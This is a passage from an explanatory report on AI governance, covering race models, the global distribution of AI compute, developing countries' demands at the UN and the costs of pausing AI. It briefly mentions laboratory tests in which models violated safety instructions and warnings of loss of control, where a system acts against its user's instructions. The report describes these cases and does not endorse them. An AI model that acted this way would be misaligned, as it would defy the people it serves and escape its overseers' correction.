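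This suggests that a shared risk assessment is not enough, but with only ten groups in each condition, a gap between five successes and two could easily arise by chance.

In a larger experiment, by contrast, unequal groups succeeded more often than equal ones. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, recruited 510 students for 85 groups of six and predicted that equal groups would do best. Only 38 percent of the equal groups reached the target. By comparison, 57 percent succeeded when half of the players had €48 and half €32, and 67 percent did when wealth was equal but a disaster would take 90 percent of some players' remaining money and 60 percent of others'. When the poorer players also stood to lose the larger share, 59 percent succeeded, although in theory nobody in those groups should have paid anything. Only the difference between 38 and 67 percent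 came close to statistical significance.

One difference between the two designs may matter. Tavoni and colleagues' poor players had a grievance as well as less money, because they had already paid and the rich players had not. Waichman and colleagues' players had no earlier payments to argue about, and in most successful groups with unequal wealth, players paid in proportion to their wealth. The earlier studies that Waichman and colleagues review also had conflicting results. With unequal wealth, the success rate fell from 87 to 62 percent in one study and rose from 60 to 70 percent in another.

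These experiments suggest that unequal wealth makes agreement harder under some conditions, and that early generosity and a chance to talk can largely make up for it. They cannot show how governments would behave, because a student who overpays loses a few euros and does not have to explain the loss to voters or a chip manufacturer.

### More facts for each side

Players in the games all accept the organisers' numbers, but governments can choose which of many kinds of scientific finding to rely on. Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that research often gives each side sound arguments for what it already wanted. In disputes over genetically modified crops, for example, molecular biologists studied what an inserted gene does in a plant and were fairly reassured, while ecologists studied what the plants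 might do in a landscape and saw reasons for caution. Neither group was doing bad science, and more research would have given both more evidence to cite.

In AI, a government that wants access can cite the economists' forecasts in the UN panel's report, and one that wants restraint can cite the laboratory tests in which models violated safety instructions. Sarewitz proposed arguing openly about values and interests first, then asking scientists how to reach the goals politicians had chosen. This is sensible if the parties can choose a goal, but if they are stuck over who pays, it mostly amounts to advising them to have the argument they are avoiding.

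The American political scientist Peter Haas was more hopeful about experts. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of specialists who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy project. When governments are unsure what a problem means for them, they turn to these specialists, who may then gain posts in ministries and change what officials think is in the country's interest. His main early case was a plan to clean up the Mediterranean that several developing countries first saw as a threat to their industry. He found that the plan's most active supporters were the countries where marine scientists and ecologists had gained access to decision-makers.

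Better science can change a country's estimate of its own stake, which is a serious objection to treating gains and losses as fixed. A finance ministry may count an AI safety rule as a pure cost until its own experts explain what an attack on the banks would do. In that case, a dispute that seemed to be about who gains and who pays was partly about facts.

But Haas's specialists promoted a policy and worked inside governments. The members of the UN's AI panel avoid making recommendations, which makes them more credible as impartial assessors but less likely to become the kind of community Haas described. National AI institutes, whose staff advise ministers every week, are probably closer to that kind of community.

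### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Information can also be about competitors. The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams race to build powerful AI, and each chooses how many safety precautions to take, which slow it down. The fastest team wins and deploys its system, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster becomes. Armstrong and his co-authors compared teams that know nothing about capabilities, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains. They found, to their surprise, that this information increases the danger.

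In a simple case, two teams have random capabilities, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Full safety slows a team by one unit, and each team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader can adopt only as much safety as its lead covers, because otherwise the follower could overtake it by cutting safety. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds. If neither team knows even its own capability, each chooses half of full safety, and the chance of disaster is one half.

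The model assumes that the faster team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its spending on safety, then state 1 wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1 and 98 percent of the time if *m* is 20.

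Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information about capabilities has two opposite effects. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, so they can put more effort into safety. States that discover they are nearly equal cut safety drastically to win. Compared with a race in which each state knows only its own capability, public information lowers the risk on average unless small leads are highly decisive. The researchers quote Albert Einstein, who said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

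More recent work also suggests that competitive position matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development at three levels of risk, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can pause or race towards superintelligence with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A frontrunner confident of winning may race, but uncertainty about the technology can leave both countries unsure of winning and make a moratorium more attractive to each. Not knowing who will win the race is close to being behind Brennan and Buchanan's veil.

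These models describe races, not negotiations, and Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that bargaining over shares describes such a contest well. But racing is each state's alternative to an agreement, so information about its rivals also changes the terms it will accept.

### What an AI panel could find out

A scientific panel on AI could report on the average risk, a danger threshold, which countries are most exposed, or who is ahead. Research on treaties gives different reasons to expect each kind of finding to help or hurt agreement.

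An agreed figure for the average risk would replace wording that governments can interpret as they like. A higher figure could make a deal possible where none was before, as it did for A and B. Greater precision about the damage seems to matter less. It made no significant difference to Barrett and Dannenberg's players, and in Finus and Pintassilgo's model it led countries to make better choices but did not increase the number that signed.

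A precise threshold might do much more to help agreement. The panel could in principle identify a level of capability beyond which developers can no longer control a system, but it would have to be very exact, since cooperation in the experiments collapsed when the threshold could be 7 percent higher or lower than expected. The panel's September brief on loss of control sets no such level. AI also differs from the poker-chip game because the total amount of restraint may not determine whether the threshold is crossed. A single developer could cross it while all the others stayed well below it.

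The panel would find it hard to compare capabilities without military data or more openness from companies. If it could, the effect on agreement would depend on how close the leaders were and how much they valued a few months' lead.

The panel could more realistically study whose banks, hospitals and power grids are most vulnerable. In Na and Shin's model, this kind of knowledge hinders agreement because the safer countries lose interest. But governments already know a good deal about their own position, including who owns the data centres, so withholding findings about exposure would not restore the uncertainty that helps countries agree. And in the three-country example, nobody could work out that country 3 should pay country 1, or how much, until scientists had identified which country was which.

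## How are computing power, models and gains distributed now?

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power by every recent count, while China's share ranges from about 5 to 15 percent depending on what researchers measure. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the count that gives China the largest share. It reports that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15 percent and the rest of the world has 10 percent.

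Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) produced those estimates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for details of about 500 systems, then added up the theoretical maximum speed of the chips in each. They included a system if, when it started operating, it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading system. The data end in March 2025 and cover only 10 to 20 percent of the AI supercomputer capacity at that time, but Pilz and colleagues think the split between countries is still broadly representative. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar figures for China as lower bounds because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

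Two later estimates track chips instead. *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives national shares based on customs records. The group's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) uses company accounts, capital spending and industry analysts' work to estimate who owns the chips.

| What researchers counted | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
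| Known AI supercomputers, by location | to March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| AI chips, by the country where they ended up | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| AI chips, by owner | end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Their combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

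China's ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Google owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The smuggled chips would therefore add about 3 percentage points to China's share, or 8 at the top of the range.

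Poor countries hardly appear in these counts. The World Bank has figures for co-location data centres, which rent out space to other companies. In June 2025 high-income countries had 77 percent of the capacity, upper-middle-income countries 18 percent, lower-middle-income countries 5 percent and low-income countries less than 0.1 percent. These centres do all kinds of computing, so the figures are only a rough guide to where AI computing power is.

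### Models and chokepoints

In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the UN panel. The panel cites Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but that report lists 50 models for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. The report used a February 2026 copy of a database that Epoch AI keeps adding to, so the panel may have had a later one. In both counts, slightly more than half of the models were American and about a third were Chinese.

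Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models by hand, looking for advances in the state of the art, historical significance or many citations. A count of notable models gives the best model of the year the same weight as one that is only interesting. American and Chinese models were closer in quality than the two countries' spending would suggest. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, yet the American lead in model performance was under three percentage points.

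Both countries depend on a few suppliers elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of those used for AI. According to the UN panel, each of the three has at least 80 percent of its world market. In each of the markets for high-bandwidth memory, cloud services and paid access to AI models, the three largest suppliers together have more than 60 percent.

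A limit on chip production would hardly work without the Netherlands or Taiwan, so both have bargaining power out of proportion to their share of the world's data centres. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

It is harder to say which government controls a given part of the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 positions that a country can occupy. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine of them, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam's own companies are linked to one position, while four are located in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips for other firms. Vietnam can tax and inspect the factories, but foreign owners may decide what the factories make and for whom. Liu and Turobov caution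 that a government does not gain control just by hosting an activity or by being home to a company linked to it.

### Who can train models, and who can only run them

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips working together, while running a finished one takes far fewer. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, uses this difference to classify countries. Countries in the "Compute North" host chips suited to training, and those in the "Compute South" host chips better suited to running models others have trained. "Compute Desert" countries have no AI chips in the public cloud, the data centres whose capacity anyone can rent.

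For their census in October 2023, the researchers checked the websites of six large American and Chinese cloud providers to see which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each location. They found 101 locations with such chips, in 30 countries and territories. China had 27 and the United States 22, but of the nine locations with the H100, then the best chip available, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. China had none, and US export controls are the obvious reason.

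If training requires at least an A100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2020, the census puts 17 countries and territories in the North and 13 in the South. India falls in the North, and Switzerland and Taiwan in the South, so the labels do not simply follow wealth or chipmaking. The census recorded the types of chip on offer but not how many there were, so a location with a handful of A100s counted as much as one with thousands. Its authors acknowledge this serious weakness. The census also left out private clusters and Google's own chips.

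ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that by 2025 researchers had found AI chips in the public clouds of 33 countries. Of these, 24 could support training and nine could only run models. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The 2023 census had also found older chips in Argentina, Chile and Peru, so the later count probably used stricter criteria. By the later count, roughly 160 of the UN's 193 member states are in the "Compute Desert", the group of countries without AI chips in public clouds.

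A developer in one of those states can still rent chips in Frankfurt or Virginia. Computing power trades easily across borders, and the World Bank puts the American share of cloud computing exports at 87 percent. But the developer's government has no jurisdiction over a foreign data centre, so it cannot send inspectors and has little recourse if the operator cuts off service.

Building data centres at home solves only part of this problem. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* covers 775 projects outside the United States and estimates that American companies operate 48 percent of them by investment value, which could make those facilities subject to American law. According to Epoch AI, governments outside the United States supported about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 through what the company calls "sovereign AI" projects, but companies rather than states appear to own most of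 those chips.

### From access to income

The UN panel distinguishes access to AI, which people can have through a phone or a cloud service, from the capacity to shape it. That capacity includes computing infrastructure, trained people, and officials who understand the technology well enough to regulate it. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, counts 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

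Access to AI alone produces no income. A firm or hospital first has to adopt the technology, which means collecting usable data, training staff and changing how they work. The practice then has to spread to other firms, sectors and regions before it has much effect on national output. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved people's sight because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients it identified.

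A hypothetical example shows how access, adoption and supplier fees affect a country's gains from AI. Suppose a model raises output by 10 percent in any firm that adopts it, and all firms are the same size. In a rich country, 90 percent of firms have access to the model and half of those adopt it, so national output rises by 4.5 percent. In a poor country, half of the firms have access and a fifth of those adopt it, so output rises by 1 percent. Giving every firm in the poor country access would increase the gain to 2 percent. If half of those firms then adopted the model, as in the rich country, the gain would be 5 percent. But if a foreign supplier charged fees equal to a third of that gain, only about 3.3 percent of output would remain in the country as a gain.

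Adoption also costs money before it brings any in. Firms first spend on data, training and reorganisation, so productivity may stay flat for years before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Governments in poor countries can do little to help fund firms through this period. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* says that public debt leaves these governments limited room for expensive AI industrial policies, and recommends that they focus on better governance and on conditions in which businesses can use AI productively.

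### How large the gains might be

The UN panel's members collected forecasts including a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would raise world output by 7 percent over a decade. In a more recent survey, the median economist expected American productivity to grow by about 1.2 percent a year up to 2030, or by 1.9 to 2 percent if AI advances rapidly. Most of the disagreement in that survey was among experts considering the same scenario. They disagreed more about how labour markets would absorb AI than about how fast it would improve.

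The panel gives reasons to expect smaller or slower gains in poorer countries, but no separate figure for them. It cites the International Monetary Fund's finding that emerging and developing economies have fewer jobs exposed to AI and are less digitally ready. Lower exposure means that AI threatens fewer jobs but can also improve fewer. In Latin America, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank found that exposure to generative AI was highest among educated urban workers with formal jobs, so a country's gains could go mainly to people who are already better off.

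These findings are tentative because most of the evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal work. The panel warns that it may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. Forecasters looking at a country of smallholders and street traders have to take most of their assumptions from studies of programmers and office staff.

### What narrows the gap and what widens it

In the leading systems that Pilz and colleagues studied, performance grew 2.5-fold a year and hardware costs grew 1.9-fold, so the hardware cost of a given amount of computing fell by about a quarter each year. This helps people who want to use AI at last year's level, but not a country that wants to compete at the frontier, where the total cost of a system is rising. The most powerful system in March 2025 cost about $7 billion to equip, and on current trends the leading system in 2030 will cost $200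 billion.

A country that uses open-weight models avoids the expense of training its own and the risk of a supplier cutting it off. Many of these models are Chinese, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a difficult choice for other countries between them and closed American ones. Most countries still depend on foreign data centres to run open-weight models.

Suppliers also have commercial reasons to reach more people. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in the Global South lags far behind, and a quarter of the world's population is still offline. Language is another barrier. According to the UN panel, over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages now have enough digital material and other foundations for developers to include them in AI systems.

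Other forces favour countries that own the technology. In the most extreme forecast the panel cites, output rises about tenfold, but wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from around 60 percent towards zero once machines do more than about 80 percent of tasks. Nearly all the income would then go to the owners of capital. A country whose people owned no chips, data centres or AI companies could use AI everywhere and still receive very little of the income from it.

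Governments that rely on taxing wages could also lose revenue when firms replace workers with foreign models. Suppose firms replace $100 million of annual wages with a $40 million annual subscription. The firms save $60 million a year, but a government that taxed those wages at 20 percent loses $20 million a year unless it finds a way to tax the savings or the supplier. Countries that host the suppliers can tax the suppliers' profits.

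Organisations can also lose access to AI models or never get it. In April 2026, AI developers gave only selected organisations access to models that were unusually good at finding software flaws, because attackers could also have used them. The panel expects national security concerns to keep limiting access to the most powerful models. Such restrictions may be justified, but they leave a bank without access exposed to flaws that its foreign competitors have already found and fixed.

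### What better evidence could settle

Many of these questions are factual, but nobody has answered them yet. Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 percent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. Comparable statistics from more countries could show whether labour laws, training or the type of work explains the difference. If AI developers released anonymised data on use, economists could also measure how quickly firms in Kenya or Peru adopt a model after they gain access to it, and how much of the resulting income goes abroad in fees. A finance ministry that feared its country was being left behind might ask for less if the data showed that the country was catching up.

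The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, about a quarter of its economic output and nearly three quarters of its AI computing power. Statistics cannot determine what share a country ought to have. The computing share looks grossly unfair if everyone on Earth has an equal claim to the technology, but less so if the chips belong to those who paid for them. Others might point out that the models learned from text and images made by people all over the world, who received nothing for them.

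## What do developing-country governments ask for?

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Developing countries' requests there and in other UN meetings fall roughly into five groups: access to models and compute, money and capacity-building, a say in making the rules, a larger share of the value from data, labour and minerals, and freedom to build their own systems.

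### Five demands

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments. Bangladesh made the plainest request for access. Its prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, skills development and affordable access to modern technologies. Technology transfer is a bigger request than access. A hospital can get access to a model through a subscription, but technology transfer requires that the country's own engineers can run, adapt and repair the system after the subscription ends. The South Centre, a Geneva-based research organisation that belongs to developing countries' governments, wants such transfers to be compulsory. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) also supports open-source AI, so that users do not depend on a single supplier.

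Developing-country governments ask for money to pay for things that access to AI models does not provide, such as electricity, data centres and trained officials. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo (DR Congo), backed a proposed UN capacity-building fund. Such funding costs donor countries more than providing access does. A developer can serve another million users of an existing model fairly cheaply, while a data centre and its power station can cost billions.

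Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants AI governed by rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", which would give small states a hearing but not necessarily a veto. DR Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story. She also objected to standards that these countries had not adequately helped to write. Chatham House reports that Costa Rica wants countries to agree by 2027 on a minimum of shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages.

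DR Congo and South Africa both connected AI to their minerals. Suminwa linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt, of which DR Congo is the largest producer. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, called for more beneficiation, which means processing minerals at home before exporting them, and for an African stake in shaping the rules. Similarly, the South Centre wants governments to treat AI training data as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control how others extract it and share in the proceeds.

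Labour is more prominent in statements by campaigners. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) lists the badly paid human work that goes into AI training among the burdens that fall on the South. The two civil society coalitions behind the statement want to apply a principle from climate law, "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but some have heavier ones.

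India and Argentina asked for different kinds of freedom. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its AI ecosystem "with the development of its own models". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wanted to protect innovators from governments, including his own. He promised not to regulate pre-emptively, to limit the liability of companies that operate with AI agents, and to offer tax incentives. Brazil and several African countries seek independence by cooperating with others. Brazil's AI plan supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners, while an African initiative builds models in African languages and prices its services in local currencies, which protects customers when their currency falls against the dollar.

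Some of these demands conflict. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI, but any effective convention would limit the freedom that Milei wants. The South Centre's demands for open-source AI and sovereign data can also conflict. If Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda each controlled Swahili text and charged for it, a small company in Nairobi would find it harder to train an open Swahili model, while Google could more easily afford the fees.

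### What the UN consultations measured

The UN asked governments and others for their priorities before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In these consultations, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

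The published ranking pools all governments, so it does not show whether poor countries want development and rich ones want safety. Very different answers from the two groups could produce the same totals. In this invented example, 60 developing and 40 developed countries respond, and each may choose several priorities.

| Number choosing capacity-building / safety | 60 developing countries | 40 developed countries | All 100 |
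|---|---|---|---|
| Rich and poor disagree | 55 / 35 | 20 / 38 | 75 / 73 |
| Rich and poor agree | 45 / 44 | 30 / 29 | 75 / 73 |

Capacity-building leads by two votes in both rows. Only a breakdown by income or region could show which row is more accurate.

The answers are also weak evidence of how likely governments think a catastrophe is. The form completed by the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked for up to four themes that were "priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". If governments answered the same question, they could choose both capacity-building and safety. A government might also have left out a danger it took seriously because it had no laboratory or regulator to work on it.

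The groups that put safety first may not have been mainly from rich countries. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Some of the disagreement may therefore be between developing-country governments and civil society groups in their own countries. After the meeting, five civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, called for a precautionary approach to AI and for bans or moratoria on uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Read Out Report*, 2026). Aneja and Gupta criticise the UN for assuming that more access to AI is desirable in itself. They argue that this hides the questions of who profits from spreading "a brittle and risky technology" and whether it helps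 development projects at all.

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers took part in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, although the United States stayed largely outside the process. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, saw views converging in four areas, which the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) sets out in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

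- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
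- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

The second point is close to what developing countries ask for, but it doesn't specify how much money would be provided or who would pay. None of the four points mentions loss of control over AI, although the UN's scientific panel had presented its report at the same meeting. The list is the co-chairs' impression of two days of discussion, so no government had to accept it as a commitment.

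### Asking scientists to measure the shares

Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, asks the panel to identify who benefits from AI's expansion and who bears the costs, and to estimate how much value companies extract from developing countries' data. Danish also asks it to examine whether AI's economic gains come from replacing workers or from making them more productive, how access to frontier models is changing, and how well existing benefit-sharing works. Benefit-sharing means deliberate arrangements that give other countries access to AI or a share of the gains from it. Danish is a programme officer at the South Centre but wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

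Economists could answer much of this with better data. The value of a country's data is harder to establish because it depends on how it is calculated. Suppose a model earns $1 billion a year and 2 percent of its training text came from Kenya. If every page counts equally, Kenya's contribution is worth $20 million. But if the contribution is measured by how much less the model would earn without the Kenyan text, it might be worth only $1 million. Both calculations are correct, so the panel would have to decide what a contributor deserves in order to choose between them.

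Danish also wants the panel to consider how countries where data originates could keep more of its value, and to advocate funding to help developing countries take part in AI negotiations. That would be difficult for a body whose mandate is to be "non-prescriptive". The measurements would be useful even without the advice, because a negotiator seeking a side payment has to know roughly who gains and how much. But a published figure for each country's losses would also give its government a minimum to insist on.

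### Divisions within the Global South

Jaishankar and Mottley are unlikely to share a negotiating position on every issue, since India can realistically plan to train large models and Barbados probably cannot. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, sort developing countries by what they can do and what they want. They assess ability by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions, and aims by national strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of international cooperation.

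Developing-country governments can be grouped into four types. Most members of the African Union put development first. The countries of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, balance between other powers' rules. India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia seek control over their own technology and regulation. Pacific and Caribbean island states have little capacity and work mainly through regional organisations and the UN.

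The September statements fit this scheme fairly well. India spoke about national models, Barbados about shared rules, and DR Congo about a fund. Argentina fits less well. Cai and Guan think capability is the main explanation and ideology operates within the limits capability sets, but Milei's hostility to regulation seems to come more from his libertarian politics than from Argentina's supply of chips.

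Cai and Guan doubt that the Global South will soon become a "third pole" beside the United States and China. They expect looser coalitions on particular issues, such as affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. This seems right, because a single set of demands would have to suit both donors and recipients, and both buyers and sellers. The United Arab Emirates could afford to pay into a fund that Malawi would draw on. A country that hopes to sell computing power to its neighbours also has less reason to want it cheap.

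They also argue that giving developing countries the ability to evaluate models, regulate purchases, build datasets and use computing power matters more than giving them seats in international negotiations. A government that cannot test a model has to trust the developer's account of it, even if it has a vote. But without a vote, a government that found a dangerous flaw in its own tests could still have no say in the international rules. The emphasis on capability is also convenient for China, where both researchers work, because Chinese diplomats have made capacity-building a central theme at the UN.

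### Conditions for restraint or older claims?

These demands are conditions for restraint only if governments make their consent to an AI agreement depend on them. In the earlier example, pact 1 left state B 1 unit worse off. Suppose state A offers B a data centre worth 2 units. If B gets it only by signing, signing leaves B 1 unit better off than refusing. If B gets it either way, signing still leaves B 1 unit worse off than refusing, so B does best by taking the data centre and rejecting the pact.

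Most of the demands predate the 2026 debate about slowing AI and look more like separate development claims. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution on AI capacity-building in July 2024, and in September 2025 Somalia's president told the Security Council that access to modern technologies "must not be a privilege of the few", according to allAfrica's *Somali President Addresses UN Security Council On Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Of the eleven governments that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, only Pakistan's discussed slowing frontier AI. It took the idea seriously but warned against "a new form of gatekeeping".

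In *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (Premium Times, 2026), Nigeria made different requests on climate and AI. On climate, it promised to work towards net-zero emissions by 2060 and said developing countries needed finance, technology transfer and capacity-building to cut emissions without giving up development. On AI, it offered no restraint and asked for no compensation, only for partners to work with its young people. It also called for Africa to process more of its raw materials, but in a passage about trade that did not mention AI.

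One obvious weakness of this evidence is that nobody had offered these governments a draft treaty with limits in it, so they had nothing to attach conditions to. A development claim can become a condition once other countries need the government's signature. Kayikwamba Wagner's objection to standards written without developing countries already comes close to being a condition, although it concerns who writes the rules rather than who pays. She made it at the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, where Bengio had warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

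Some governments, most clearly Nigeria's, may ask for access mainly because they do not expect a catastrophe. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said in the speech that the country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia" and attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. He compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hand and save a life in a surgeon's. The comparison fits misuse but leaves out the danger Bengio described, in which the system acts against its user's instructions. If Nigeria's government thinks that danger is imaginary, it disagrees with the UN panel about a fact.

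Nigeria has shown concern about AI's risks in general. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that in December 2024 its House of Representatives gave a second reading to bills on AI, one of which provides for risk assessments and penalties. The African Union's 2024 strategy also covers AI's risks, but its list differs from Bengio's. Okolo and Raji summarise its categories as environmental harm, failures such as bias and poor data protection, structural problems such as unemployment and unequal access, and threats to African values, including misinformation. A government working from that list could support strict rules on data centres' water use but see little reason to pause the training of frontier models.

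Some governments that make these demands also support caution, so weak concern about catastrophe cannot explain all the demands. Somalia's president asked for comprehensive global regulation of AI in the same speech as technology transfer, and Pakistan accepted that the case for pacing was worth considering. In the same month, Donald Trump called concern about AI risk a "hoax", so dismissing the danger is not limited to poor countries.

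A government can also believe Bengio's warnings of catastrophe and still talk mainly about clinics and cobalt, because it has more influence over development. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right conditions. A finance minister can help create those conditions but has almost no influence over whether a laboratory in California loses control of a model. The UN consultation could have asked each government how likely it thought a catastrophe was, and what it would want in return for accepting limits on AI. The answers could have helped distinguish governments that doubt the risk from those that have little power to reduce it.

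## Who would bear the costs of slowing or restricting AI?

Governments, companies and campaigners have tried or proposed five main kinds of restraint: a pause in training frontier models, caps on compute, export controls on chips, restricted release of powerful models, and limits on open-weight models. Each hurts different people. A training pause, for example, would cost OpenAI a great deal but would cost a clinic in Malawi nothing at first. An order cutting off foreign users could take away the clinic's software overnight.

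### Slowing the frontier

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, would itself have to slow down under the best-known proposal of 2026, which came from its head, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to keep up. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they could check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

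Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so the plan is milder than a pause. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed the idea but did not help work out the details. Finland and Norway launched a separate appeal at the UN for independent tests before release, common standards and perhaps an international institution. Jahangir and Hendrix report that 22 leaders supported it at the start.

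An outright pause would hit frontier companies and their investors first. The companies have bought chips and hired researchers to build models that a pause would prohibit. Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $47 billion a year in June, and investors had recently valued the company at almost a trillion dollars, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). That valuation makes sense only if investors expect much more growth. The US government would lose tax revenue and perhaps some of its military advantage.

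But a coordinated pause would also save these companies money, because each builds its next model partly to keep up with the others. If they all paused, they could keep selling their current models without worrying that a rival would release a better one. Competition law generally forbids companies to make such agreements, which is presumably why Amodei says some forms of coordination need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

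Users in poor countries would lose whatever benefits the unbuilt models would have brought them, and people waiting for a cure might lose the most. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### A treaty that caps compute

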